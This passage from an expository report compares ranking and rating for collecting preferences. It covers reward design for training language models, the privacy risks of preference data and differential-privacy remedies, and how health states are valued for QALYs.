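Another way to use both formats is to give each one the questions it suits. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), Wu, Zhou and colleagues did this for the AI search assistant on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Annotators first scored each answer on minimum standards, such as whether it was safe, properly formatted and supported by the evidence. They then compared the answers side by side and said which was better overall.

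This division makes sense because a rater can judge whether an answer invents a fact without comparing it to another answer, but it is harder to judge in isolation whether an answer is concise or covers enough ground. The training data follow the same pattern, with yes-or-no labels for objective standards and comparisons for subjective qualities.

One group of annotators scored answers without seeing the AI judge's reasoning, so that it couldn't sway them. Another group used the reasoning to look for subtle errors. Senior experts settled the cases where the groups disagreed.

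Annotators don't seem to discard failing answers before comparing them. The minimum standards take effect later, in the reward used for training:

reward = B × U

U is a weighted average of the scores for qualities such as usefulness and conciseness. B is the geometric mean of (s + 0.01) / 1.01 across the minimum standards, where s is the score for each standard and runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying U by B should stop a model from compensating for a false claim with a pleasant style.

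B only weakly penalizes an answer for failing a minimum standard. An answer that completely fails one of the nine standards and passes the other eight has a B of (0.01 / 1.01)^(1/9), or about 0.60. With a U of 0.9, its reward is 0.54, which is higher than the 0.50 given to an answer that passes all nine but has a U of 0.5. A developer who never wants to reward an answer that posts the landlord's address should set the reward to zero when that standard fails, or remove such answers before comparing the rest.

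Even so, the formula did better than a weighted sum of the scores. On the researchers' own AI-based measure, the model trained with the formula scored 0.984 for avoiding invented facts, compared with 0.971 for the weighted sum, and 0.709 for handling unreliable evidence, compared with 0.586. In a live test, the share of searches where people spent more than five seconds on the answer rose by 1.03%, and the rate at which they immediately searched again fell by 2.81%. But the live test compared the new model with one that had not had this reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the two-step annotation helped. Wu and colleagues didn't test the two-step annotation against ratings alone or comparisons alone.

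### Comparing only when ratings tie

Developers can save effort by asking for a comparison only when the ratings don't settle which output is better. Dery (2024) tested this in *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* with university students who graded one another's presentations on five levels from "Needs improvement" to "Outstanding". Students grade generously, and in one session with ten projects, six tied at a median grade of "Outstanding" and the other four at "Very Good".

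Dery's system, R2R (Rating to Ranking), works like this:

1. The student grades a project straight after the presentation.
2. If the student has already given another project that grade, the app asks which of the two is better.
3. If the new project wins, the app compares it with the next-best project with the same grade, and continues until the new project loses or has beaten them all.

Across ten sessions with 244 students, the app asked each student for between 6.5 and 14.6 comparisons on average, 62% to 77% fewer than asking about every pair. In the first session, students gave ten grades and about 14 comparisons. That is about 24 answers in total, slightly more than the 22 or so comparisons an efficient sorting method needs for ten items. But the teacher got grades as well as a ranking, and the students didn't have to look at anything twice.

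R2R also left fewer ties in the final class ranking than methods that used only the grades, as expected, since it made students break their own ties. They couldn't answer "equal", so some of their choices were probably arbitrary, and nobody checked whether the finer ranking was more accurate. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators had no consistent preference in more than half of the pairs with equal scores, so a similar system for AI training should let people confirm a tie.

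R2R always ranks a project with a higher grade above one with a lower grade. If a student gives one project a 5 and another a 4 but would choose the second in a direct comparison, the app doesn't detect the reversal. A developer could catch some of these reversals by also asking raters to compare a few pairs whose ratings are only one point apart.

People might also avoid giving equal grades once they learn that ties lead to more questions. Dery looked for this and found no clear sign that students changed how often they gave the top two grades as a session went on.

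*Introspective X Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to a whole dataset. An AI judge normally scores training documents one at a time. When the documents are so similar in quality that the scores bunch together, the judge compares them in pairs instead. Each document appears in seven comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores.

### Many small ratings instead of one

A rubric is a checklist of criteria, such as "gives the deadline for disputing the deduction" or "is easy to follow". It breaks one rating into many smaller ones, often with yes-or-no answers. Two annotators who disagree about whether a reply deserves a 5 or a 6 might still agree that it leaves out the deadline.

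In *RLBFF* (Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built such criteria from the written feedback that accompanies HelpSteer3. An AI model read each comment, listed the criteria mentioned, and noted whether the answer met each one. The model had to quote the supporting words, which reduced fabrication. The researchers dropped criteria that an answer only partly met, then kept only those for which every other annotator had mentioned something similar. This left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million criteria.

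They trained a reward model to predict "yes" or "no" for a given prompt, answer and criterion. The reward is

log P(yes) − log P(no)

A 90% chance of "yes" gives a reward of 2.2, and a 50% chance gives 0. The table compares this model with two others trained on judgments of the same prompts and answers. RM-Bench and JudgeBench, harder successors to RewardBench, mostly test whether a model can identify correct answers.

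| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons (Bradley-Terry) | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| One yes-or-no rating of helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Many yes-or-no criteria | 83.6 | 76.3 |

A single good-or-bad rating did at least as well as comparisons, and splitting it into criteria helped more. But the third model, which used those criteria, had an advantage because the researchers gave it the criterion that suited each part of the test. When they gave it "accuracy of information" every time, its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9.

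The choice of comparisons also mattered about as much as the format. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that a Bradley-Terry model trained only on the multilingual comparisons scored 82.4 on RM-Bench, 1.2 points below the model trained on criteria. On the hardest questions, where the worse answer is longer or has more formatting, the two scored 80.0 and 80.5, while the model trained on all the comparisons scored 64.2. So either criteria or a better selection of comparisons can stop a reward model from favouring long answers.

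The criteria seemed to make better use of people's explanations. In 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference* had trained models to write out the annotators' reasons before choosing an answer. Those models scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while similar models that learned only the choice scored 90.0.

Wang and colleagues also used their approach to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its score on Arena Hard v2, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with a Bradley-Terry reward model raised it to 47.5. The criteria-based reward model in this test could reason before each verdict and needed roughly a hundred times as much computing, so the criteria may not be the only reason for the larger gain.

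There is less evidence that rubrics make people agree more. Wang and colleagues argue that annotators will find it easier to agree on "concise" or "not concise" than on degrees of concision, but they didn't measure this. Three volunteers checked whether 126 of the extracted criteria and verdicts matched the original feedback. The majority supported the AI's extraction 88.9% of the time, but the volunteers agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of 0.447). They were checking a reading of someone else's comment, which should be easier than judging the answer itself.

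The quality of a rubric also depends on who writes it. Wu and colleagues tested a model trained on expert examples to write a new rubric for each search. It gave the higher score to the answer people preferred in 72.1% of pairs, barely more than the 70.9% for a reward model that reasoned without a rubric. Their own system, which scores answers on separate criteria that experts designed for the search assistant, reached 86.5%. Experts also repeatedly corrected the AI judges that applied those criteria.

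A developer who wants a single score still has to decide how much each criterion counts. If every "yes" is worth one point, a reply to the tenant that is clear, polite and brief but gives the wrong deadline scores higher than one that is correct but long-winded and blunt. Comparing whole replies could help set the weights, because annotators who keep choosing the correct reply show that the deadline matters more than the other three criteria together.

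## How do the two methods fare with private and sensitive matters?

Training on rankings or ratings assumes that people answer the questions honestly. When a question touches on debt, illness, sex or politics, they may refuse to answer, or give an answer that makes them look better. A hacker, an employer or anyone who can probe the trained model may also learn their answers later. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other, and can make it worse. For example, if a cleverly worded choice gets people to be honest about their debts, a leak of their answers will do them more harm.

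Private details cause less trouble for either method when they aren't the annotator's own. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people judged 1,350 pairs of messages that AI agents had written for invented users. They marked whether each message leaked sensitive information, whether it left out anything relevant, and which message they preferred. They agreed with each other on 78.1% of preferences and 78.4% of leak labels, so comparing and rating were about equally reliable. The researchers had kept only pairs where most of their AI judges agreed on a winner, though, which probably made the comparisons easier. Agreement on omissions, corrected for chance, was low (a kappa of 0.12), partly because annotators marked few omissions and partly because they saw only the two messages and couldn't easily tell what both had left out.

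### Refusals and flattering answers

Refusals bias both rankings and ratings when the people who refuse have different preferences from those who answer. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are in debt, and 80% of them prefer a blunt reply about bankruptcy, compared with 20% of the others, so users overall are evenly split. If half of the indebted users skip the question, only 40% of the remaining answers favour the blunt reply, and collecting more answers in the same way won't fix this.

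People sometimes change their answers to seem more acceptable, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for it: people fear real consequences such as a fine, worry about what others will think, or don't want to admit something to themselves. Anonymity may help with the first two but not the third.

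To measure the bias, Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that checked each person's answer against a record. In a study of businesses in Uganda, 85% of tax evaders denied evading tax. People rarely confess to things they haven't done, so the errors don't cancel out. People asked directly also reported less than half the true amount of social security fraud, and of cheating in some experiments. The errors were small for less embarrassing facts, such as whether someone had finished higher education.

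Most of these were direct questions about behaviour, so they show how badly people can distort their answers, but not whether asking for a ranking would reduce the distortion.

### Does a forced choice get more honest answers?

People can usually tell which end of a rating scale looks good. Asked to rate "I keep my promises" from 1 to 5, a job applicant will choose 5. Some personality tests therefore make people rank several statements by how well each describes them. *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format* explains that the designers of these tests group statements that sound equally good, such as "I keep my promises" and "I stay calm under pressure", so that no order is more flattering than another. This works only if the designers judge correctly how good each statement sounds and the people taking the test agree with them.

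Researchers test such formats by comparing people who answer honestly with people who have a reason to make a good impression. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* reviews the widely varying results. In one study, faking changed scores by 0.96 standard deviations on ratings but only 0.26 on forced choices, while in another the figures were 0.41 and 0.24. A third found similar effects on both formats. Earlier meta-analyses favour forced choice overall but still show some faking with it. One put the average effect on forced-choice tests at 0.40 when different people gave the honest and the faked answers, and 0.58 when the same people gave both.

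Another approach is to check how closely a trait score follows a separate measure of people's tendency to give flattering answers. In *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, agreeableness scores had a correlation of 0.60 with that measure when they came from ratings and 0.44 when they came from forced choices. Statistically correcting the ratings also lowered the correlation, but it reduced their agreement with the forced-choice scores from 0.89 to 0.53. The correction may have removed some real differences in agreeableness along with the flattery.

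Bäckström and Björklund (2023), in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, doubt that the format matters much. In their simulations, the two formats gave nearly the same information, including about respondents' tendency to flatter themselves, when the test was long and mixed positive with negative statements. They recommend neutral wording in either format. This doesn't really contradict the better results for forced choice, because pairing a flattering statement with an unflattering one leaves an obvious good answer, and most of the benefit seems to come from pairing statements that are equally flattering.

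Pairs of chatbot answers usually aren't matched for how respectable they look. If one reply explains how to hide income from a spouse and the other declines, an annotator who wants to look respectable will favor the refusal, whether ranking or rating. A developer could match the replies for respectability, but then the comparison would no longer test the difference that matters, which is between helping and declining.

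### Hiding the sensitive feature among others

Varying many features at once also makes a choice less revealing. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two profiles, such as two political candidates who differ in age, job, party, race and policies. Someone who chooses the white candidate could have chosen him for his policies, and may not realise that the study is about race.

Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2022), in *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?*, tested this by comparing a standard version, where every feature varied, with one where the two profiles differed only in the sensitive feature. The standard version seemed to reduce the bias by an amount equal to about two-thirds of the sensitive feature's measured effect, or about 6 percentage points if that feature changed people's choices by 9. Horiuchi and colleagues call the result exploratory because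 it changed somewhat with the statistical model.

Other experiments give less support. Dahl, in *Social desirability bias in candidate conjoint experiments*, randomly assigned 7,059 people to three designs that varied how noticeable the sensitive feature was and how much room people had to justify their choice. Another version of the paper, with six designs, reports that the design had a large effect on whether people noticed the sensitive feature but no detectable effect on how they answered. If hiding the feature made people honest, their answers should have changed too.

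Profiles with many features are also hard to judge. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight well-known conjoint studies and found that much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random. Random answers tend to make every feature seem less important, including the sensitive one, so a change in that feature's measured effect doesn't necessarily mean that people have become more or less honest.

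### What stored answers reveal

One answer rarely identifies anyone, although it can still be embarrassing. A choice between two replies has only two possible answers, a rating from 1 to 7 has seven, and a ranking of four items has 24. A long series of answers is more likely to identify someone because it has many more possible patterns. Twenty choices have about a million, and twenty ratings on a five-point scale have about 95 trillion, far more than there are people. Real answers vary less than that, because most people like the same things, but unusual answers make a person easier to identify.

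Ratings can identify people even after their names are removed. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings from roughly 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed the subscribers' names but kept their scores, from one to five stars, and the dates. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight ratings with their dates were enough to single out 99% of the subscribers in the data, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

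To put names to the Netflix records, the researchers compared them with public reviews on the film site IMDb. They checked only a few dozen reviewers and found two strong matches. Someone who had publicly reviewed a handful of harmless films could expose everything they had rated on Netflix, including films that hinted at their politics, religion or sexuality. Netflix cancelled a second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from a regulator.

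Replacing star ratings with rankings would not have kept people anonymous, because much of the identifying information was in which films they had watched and when. A dated list of comparisons between obscure films could be just as distinctive. Paid annotators have some protection because the developer chooses what they judge, but users who rate replies in an app also reveal what they asked about.

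Annotators may be less anonymous than they think. Bursztyn and colleagues cite 2013 research that found supposedly anonymous Mechanical Turk worker IDs could reveal who people were. They also cite an estimate that postcode, gender and date of birth together identify 87% of Americans.

### Finding people's preferences in a trained model

Even if nobody steals the dataset, a model trained on it may leak information. A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) built one for preference data in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*. For each answer in a record, the attacker divides its probability after training by its probability before, which is the ratio used in DPO's loss, and then subtracts the losing answer's ratio from the winning answer's. DPO training increases this difference, so a large one suggests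 that the record was in the training data.

Feng and colleagues scored the attack by how often it gives a random training record a higher number than a random unused one, so guessing scores 0.5. On programming questions, the attack scored 0.93 against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO and 0.52 against the same model trained through a reward model and reinforcement learning. The gap makes sense because only DPO trains the language model directly on people's choices. The attack hardly worked on film reviews (0.56 for DPO), probably because the model learned that easy task without memorising examples. The attacker needs the text of the record and access to both models' probabilities, which is realistic for open models but much less so for a commercial chatbot.

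In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct threat, in which an attacker knows the prompt and both answers and tries to infer which one the annotator preferred. Training makes guesses based on a model's scores more accurate even for new pairs, because the model learns what people generally like. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured how much more the guesses improved for pairs used in training than for new ones. With ordinary DPO, the difference was between 7 and 10 percentage points on three datasets. Neither study attacked models trained on ratings, so they don't show that ratings would leak less.

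### Adding noise to each answer

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, which protects answers before anyone collects them. For a choice between two options, a device or program reports the true answer with a fixed probability and the opposite answer otherwise, so nobody who sees "B" can be sure that the person chose B.

Differential privacy makes this protection precise. A method has it at level ε (epsilon) if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Work on preference data often uses a narrower version called label privacy, which protects only the annotator's answer and treats the prompt and replies as public. With ε = 1, a report can multiply an attacker's odds by at most 2.7, so an attacker who thought there was a 50% chance that someone preferred B can become at most 73% sure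 of it.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, give the formula for choosing the best of K options:

P(reporting the true answer) = e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

Each wrong answer has a probability of 1 / (e^ε + K − 1). The same formula works for any question with K possible answers, including ratings and full rankings. This method is equivalent to answering truthfully some of the time and picking from all K answers at random otherwise. The last column of the table shows how often the answer is given truthfully rather than picked at random when ε = 1.

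| Question | Possible answers | True answer reported | Chance level | Truthful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| Best of four | 4 | 48% | 25% | 30% |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 5 | 40% | 20% | 26% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 7 | 31% | 14% | 20% |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 11% | 4% | 7% |

More detailed questions need more noise, because the true answer has to be hidden among more possible answers. For a full ranking, the noise cancels the benefit of the extra detail. Any given pair of items appears in its true order in only 53% of the reported rankings. A developer would do better to ask each person about one random pair, which gives the true answer 73% of the time.

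Randomized response should also make people more candid, because they can always deny that the reported answer is their real one. But Bursztyn and colleagues found that it sometimes fails to improve accuracy, since the procedure can confuse people or make the topic seem more sensitive. Having an app add the noise is less confusing, but users then have to trust the app. If they still alter their answers, correcting for the noise recovers only the altered ones.

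### Correcting for the noise

A developer who knows the amount of noise can subtract its effect from the totals. Suppose 70% of people prefer A. With ε = 1, the expected share of reports for A is

0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.27 ≈ 0.59

To work backwards, the developer subtracts 0.27, the share of reports A would get if nobody preferred it, and divides by 0.46, the truthful share, which gives 0.70 again. But the division magnifies chance variation, so the developer needs about 5.4 times as many people for the same precision.

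Training needs a correction too, because the noise shrinks the gaps between scores just as careless clicks do. Without it, if 99% of people prefer A, a reward model would learn a gap of 1 instead of 4.6. Chowdhury and colleagues change the loss so that, on average, the noisy reports move the scores in the same direction as the true answers would.

Privacy loss also adds up across comparisons. Someone who makes ten comparisons at ε = 1 has a total ε of 10, which lets an attacker's odds grow by a factor of up to 22,000. Keeping the total at 1 would mean using 0.1 for each comparison, and then each report would be true only 52.5% of the time. Repeating a question also weakens privacy. If the software adds fresh noise each time, the majority of three reports is right 82% of the time. Saving the first noisy answer and resending it avoids this, but doesn't help with new questions about the same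 subject.

This puts ratings at a further disadvantage if the aim is to learn which of two replies someone prefers. That takes two ratings, so each gets an ε of only 0.5, and on a five-point scale each reported rating matches the person's real one 29% of the time.

### Noise for ordered scales

Ratings can do better than the table suggests if the noise takes their order into account. The standard way of adding noise is as likely to change a 5 to a 1 as to a 4, even though a 4 would distort the average less.

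One method, named after the statistician John Duchi, converts each rating to one of the two ends of the scale. On a five-point scale, a 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5, so the software turns it into a 5 with 75% probability and a 1 with 25% probability. It then applies two-way randomized response, which keeps that result 73% of the time at ε = 1 and otherwise switches it to the other end. The developer corrects the average as before. If everyone's true rating is 4, estimating the average with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1,770 people, compared with 2,570 for the standard method. On a seven-point scale where everyone's true rating is 5, it takes about 4,100 people instead of 8,700.

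The drawback is that the reports now contain information only about the average rating. A reply that everyone rates 3 looks the same as one that half rate 1 and half rate 5. The method also treats the steps of the scale as equal in size.

Rankings can benefit from the same idea if the noise is more likely to produce orders close to the true one. For four items at ε = 1, making orders less likely the more pairs they reverse raises the average chance of getting a given pair right from 53% to 56%. That is still far below the 73% for asking about a single pair.

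### What private training costs

PrivDPO, a method by Jiang and colleagues, adds the noise during training. Suppose the annotator picks A, and ordinary DPO would push the model towards A with a strength of 0.27. At ε = 1, PrivDPO pushes it towards A with a strength of 0.85 in 73% of cases and towards B with a strength of 1.31 in the other 27%. The average push is still 0.27 towards A. If the annotator had picked B, the same two pushes would occur with their probabilities swapped, so seeing one of them gives only weak evidence of the annotator's choice.

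The table shows how often models with about 3 billion parameters favoured the answer that people preferred, on test data from an Anthropic dataset.

| Model | Ordinary DPO | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Flipped labels, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 62.5% | 59.8% | 56.9% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 64.8% | 63.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 66.2% | 64.9% | 61.1% | 62.7% |

At ε = 1, privacy protection lowered performance by one to three percentage points. Most figures come from a single training run, and repeated runs typically differed by about one point, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. At ε = 0.5, PrivDPO also cut the attacker's extra advantage on training pairs to less than one point.

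PrivDPO beat randomly flipped labels every time, but Jiang and colleagues didn't correct for the flips. Applying the correction from Chowdhury and colleagues to flipped labels gives the same updates as PrivDPO, apart from a constant factor. People's own devices could therefore flip the answers, and the developer would never need to see the true ones.

The guarantee covers one comparison, though, and annotators usually make many. In Whitfill and Slocum's study, five people named payments for 25,000 pairs, an average of 5,000 pairs each. At ε = 1 per pair, each person's total ε would be around 5,000, which would not meaningfully protect a political leaning that shows up across hundreds of answers.

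### Does the cost vanish with more data?

It depends on who adds the noise. Chowdhury and colleagues studied reward models in which the score is a weighted sum of d known features and people follow the Bradley-Terry model. Leaving out constants, the error from n comparisons without privacy is √(d/n). If each person adds noise before answering, the extra error is about

1/(e^ε − 1) × √(d/n)

Both errors shrink at the same rate, so privacy multiplies the number of answers needed, however large the dataset. If people instead trust the developer with their true answers and the developer adds noise once during training, the extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/(εn). With 100 times as many answers, the ordinary error falls to a tenth and the extra error to a hundredth, so the extra error eventually becomes negligible by comparison.

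Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, reach a similar conclusion about picking the best answer to each prompt. The expected loss from picking wrong answers falls exponentially as the dataset grows, at a rate that depends on how close the options are. Keeping the labels private leaves this rate unchanged in the limit of very large datasets. Their method also adds noise after collecting people's true answers, so it protects them from someone who studies the results but not from a breach of the developer's records.

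In experiments in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), models trained on noisy labels learned more as ε rose, but still won less often than a DPO model trained without privacy, which had a win rate of 70.4%. The private method was also designed to be cautious in other ways, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

### When the prompt is the secret

Hiding which reply someone preferred does little to protect their privacy if the prompt identifies them. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks about switching medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The message contains no name, but few people fit the description. The diagnosis is also far more sensitive than the choice between two replies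 about it. A question about a missed mortgage payment has the same problem, as do many questionnaires for patients and investors.

Protecting the whole record takes much more noise than protecting only the choice between two options, since the text can vary in far more ways. The usual method limits how much each record can change the model and adds noise to all of the model's parameters. When Jiang and colleagues tried this with DPO and a very weak privacy guarantee (ε = 16), the Qwen model favoured the preferred answer only 55% of the time, compared with 64% without privacy, and training took six times as long.

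Cho and Sun add noise only while training the reward model. The original language model then writes several replies, and the private reward model picks one. This step uses no further private data, so it adds nothing to the privacy loss, ε. Because the language model is unchanged, the worst a noisy reward model can do is pick one of its poorer replies. In tests with a small Gemma model, this method did better than earlier private methods at every level of privacy they tried.

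Developers can also train on artificial records that imitate the private ones. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), the attack by Feng and colleagues did little better than guessing on models trained with such data, but adding noise during training on the real records did not protect those records well enough. A simpler option is to have annotators judge replies to invented people, as in *PrivacyAlign*. But annotators who have never had Parkinson's or missed a mortgage payment may not know which reply would help someone who has.

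## How are ranking and rating used for health decisions?

A health service with a limited budget may have to choose between a drug for back pain and a drug for depression, so it needs a common measure of benefit. Many health services use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is a year in full health or its equivalent. Full health has a value of 1, being dead is 0, and states that people consider worse than being dead are negative. To find the values in between, health economists have tried ratings, rankings and mixtures of the two.

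### Visual scales, time trade-offs and choice experiments

A visual scale is a form of rating in which people mark a state of health on a line that usually runs from 0, the worst health they can imagine, to 100, the best. If someone puts back pain at 60, being dead at 10 and full health at 95, the value of back pain is (60 − 10) / (95 − 10), or about 0.59. Marking a line is quick, but people don't have to give anything up to do it, so the 60 doesn't show what they would sacrifice to be rid of the pain.

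A time trade-off asks about a sacrifice directly. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago* describes the usual procedure, in which people choose between ten years in a state of health and a shorter life in full health. For severe back pain, it might go like this:

1. The interviewer offers ten years with the pain or five years in full health. The person chooses ten years with the pain.
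2. The interviewer raises the healthy life to eight years, and the person now prefers it.
3. At seven years, the person can't choose between them. The value of the state is 7/10, or 0.7.

If people value a year with the pain at 0.7 QALYs, ten years with it are worth 7 QALYs, so a cure that lasts those ten years adds 3. If the cure costs £60,000, each added QALY costs £20,000. If people had valued a year with the pain at 0.8, the same cure would add only 2 QALYs, at £30,000 each.

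For states worse than being dead, researchers can add healthy years before the bad state. Ramos-Goñi, Rivero-Arias and colleagues (2013), in *Dealing with the health state 'dead' when using discrete choice experiments*, offered a choice between ten years in full health followed by five years in a bad state, and *T* years in full health. The value of the bad state is (*T* − 10) / 5, where *T* is the number of years that makes the two options equally good. If *T* is nine, the person would give up one healthy year to avoid the five bad ones, so the value is −0.2.

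The time trade-off is made up of pairwise comparisons but produces a cardinal value, because years of life serve as the unit, much as money does in willingness to pay. It has similar weaknesses. It assumes that the tenth year matters as much as the first, and people who answer in years may give too much weight to length of life, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did to dollar prizes. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) also point out in *Time trade-off* that the task has no agreed version, so values from different studies often can't be compared.

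Critics say that time trade-off is hard to understand and mentally tiring, according to *Transforming discrete choice experiment latent scale values for EQ-5D-3L*. But in *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013), 121 people each valued ten health states, and 95% said the task was easy to understand. People can understand a question and still find it hard to answer, so the task may still be tiring.

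In a choice experiment, people choose the better of two health states. Ramos-Goñi and colleagues asked 400 people in Barcelona to make ten such choices each. In one pair, the first state meant being unable to walk about, wash or carry on with usual activities, with moderate pain and severe anxiety. The second meant only moderate problems with all three, but extreme pain and anxiety. About 85% chose the first. Choices like these show that people weigh pain and anxiety heavily, without anyone having to put a number on either.

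### Why choices need an anchor

Suppose a choice experiment gives full health a hidden score of 4, mild pain 3 and severe pain 1. The choices depend only on the differences between these scores, and nobody compared any of the states with being dead. Being dead could therefore have almost any score below 4. To put the states on the QALY scale, a researcher has to calculate

value = (score − score of being dead) / (4 − score of being dead)

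and the answer depends on the missing number:

| Score of being dead | Value of mild pain | Value of severe pain | QALYs from ten years of mild instead of severe pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
| −4 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 2.5 |

Every row fits the same choices equally well, but a drug that reduces severe pain to mild pain is worth four times as much in the first row as in the last. Collecting more choices between states of ill health wouldn't show which row is right.

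One remedy is to include being dead among the options. Ramos-Goñi and colleagues asked after each choice whether either state was worse than being dead. About half of the participants never said yes, and some people would refuse to say so of any state on religious grounds. Their answers show that they rank being dead last, but not how much worse they consider it than the other states. This had a limited effect in practice, because a model that excluded these participants gave fairly similar values.

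Another remedy is to find the value of the worst state by time trade-off, then rescale the choice scores to run from that value to 1. In the Barcelona study, this gave lower values than asking about being dead, and using time trade-offs alone gave the lowest values. The value of the worst state can also come from a visual scale. Webb, O'Dwyer and colleagues, in the *Proceedings of Patient Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs) Conference Birmingham 2018*, needed each person to rate only full health, the worst state and being dead. They still dropped 58 of their 516 participants for giving illogical ratings or the same answer throughout.

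Researchers can also add a length of life to each option. Bansback, Hole and colleagues (2014), in *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, gave 1,799 people in the UK 15 such choices each. If people split evenly between ten years with back pain and seven years in full health, life with back pain has a value of 0.7, as in the time trade-off. Living no years at all has a value of 0.

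### How the EQ-5D got its values

The EQ-5D is a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels for each area, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 3,125 possible health states. Nobody could value them all, so researchers ask people about a sample of the states and use the answers to estimate 20 weights, one for each level worse than "no problems" in each area.

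In *Valuing health-related quality of life*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) used both kinds of question to estimate values for England. Each of 996 people completed ten time trade-offs and seven choices. In their hybrid model, both sets of answers depend on the same 20 weights, apart from a difference in scale. The time trade-offs fix the positions of 0 and 1, and the choices help estimate the weights. The model rated 5.1% of the states as worse than being dead, compared with more than a third under the older values for the three-level questionnaire.

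NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost, did not adopt these values. In 2025 it still preferred the older ones, according to a *Protocol for the economic evaluation of individualised (early) patient-directed rehabilitation*. Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) replaced them in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, which uses time trade-offs alone. The study interviewed 1,200 people about 102 health states and excluded answers that participants said they would reconsider. *EQ-5D population norms for England* reports that NICE has required the new values for assessments of treatments for adults since 27 August 2026.

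NICE reports that the change raised the cost per QALY by an average of 59% for the medicines in its analysis that don't affect how long people live. For a medicine with exactly that rise, the measured benefit falls by 37%, although the medicine works as well as before. Both sets of values are based on time trade-offs, so the sample, the questionnaire and the statistical model can matter as much as the format.

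### Choices and visual scales head to head

*Head-to-head comparison of health-state values derived by a probabilistic choice model* (Krabbe, Stolk and colleagues, 2016) used both ranking and rating with 1,775 people in Canada, England, the Netherlands and the United States. Each person chose between two health states ten times. After each choice, they marked both states on a visual scale, starting with the one they had chosen.

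Choosing took 33 seconds on average and rating took 23, but people had already read both descriptions before rating them, so the times don't show that rating is quicker. Few people dropped out, between 4 and 14 per country, and because everyone did both tasks, it's impossible to tell which one made them quit.

The values from choices looked more consistent across countries than those from ratings, but the comparison favours choices. Each country's choice values correlated at 0.99 or higher with the values for all four countries together, compared with 0.93 to 0.95 for ratings. The choice values were predictions from a formula with 20 weights, which smooths out chance variation, while each rating was a raw average from about 22 people per country. Fitting the same kind of formula to the ratings would probably have closed much of the gap.

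The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.93, so they mostly agreed about which states were worse, but they agreed less about how much worse. The average ratings nearly all fell between 40 and 70, even though the states ranged from modest problems to severe ones. The relationship between the two sets was also curved, so equal steps on the visual scale were not equal steps on the choice scale. Krabbe and colleagues prefer choices because visual scales have known biases. That seems reasonable, though we can't tell from their data which scale correctly measures how far apart the states are.

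Both choices and time trade-offs sometimes put health states in an order that doesn't make sense. In the model from Krabbe and colleagues, slight pain came out worse than moderate pain, though the difference was small enough to be chance. In Barcelona, one state had an average time trade-off value of −0.4, while a state that differed only in having worse anxiety got a higher value, −0.147. Only about 20 people valued each state there, which is few for a task with such varied answers.

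### Choosing what a transplant system should achieve

People's choices can also set an algorithm's goals. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the results of two ways of allocating donor hearts across the United States. In one example, the second option gained 0.7 more years of life per donor heart and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but it gave transplants to 55 fewer patients a year from disadvantaged communities. People could choose either option or say that it was too close to call.

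Unlike whole chatbots, whole transplant systems are practical to compare in one question, because six numbers summarise each one.

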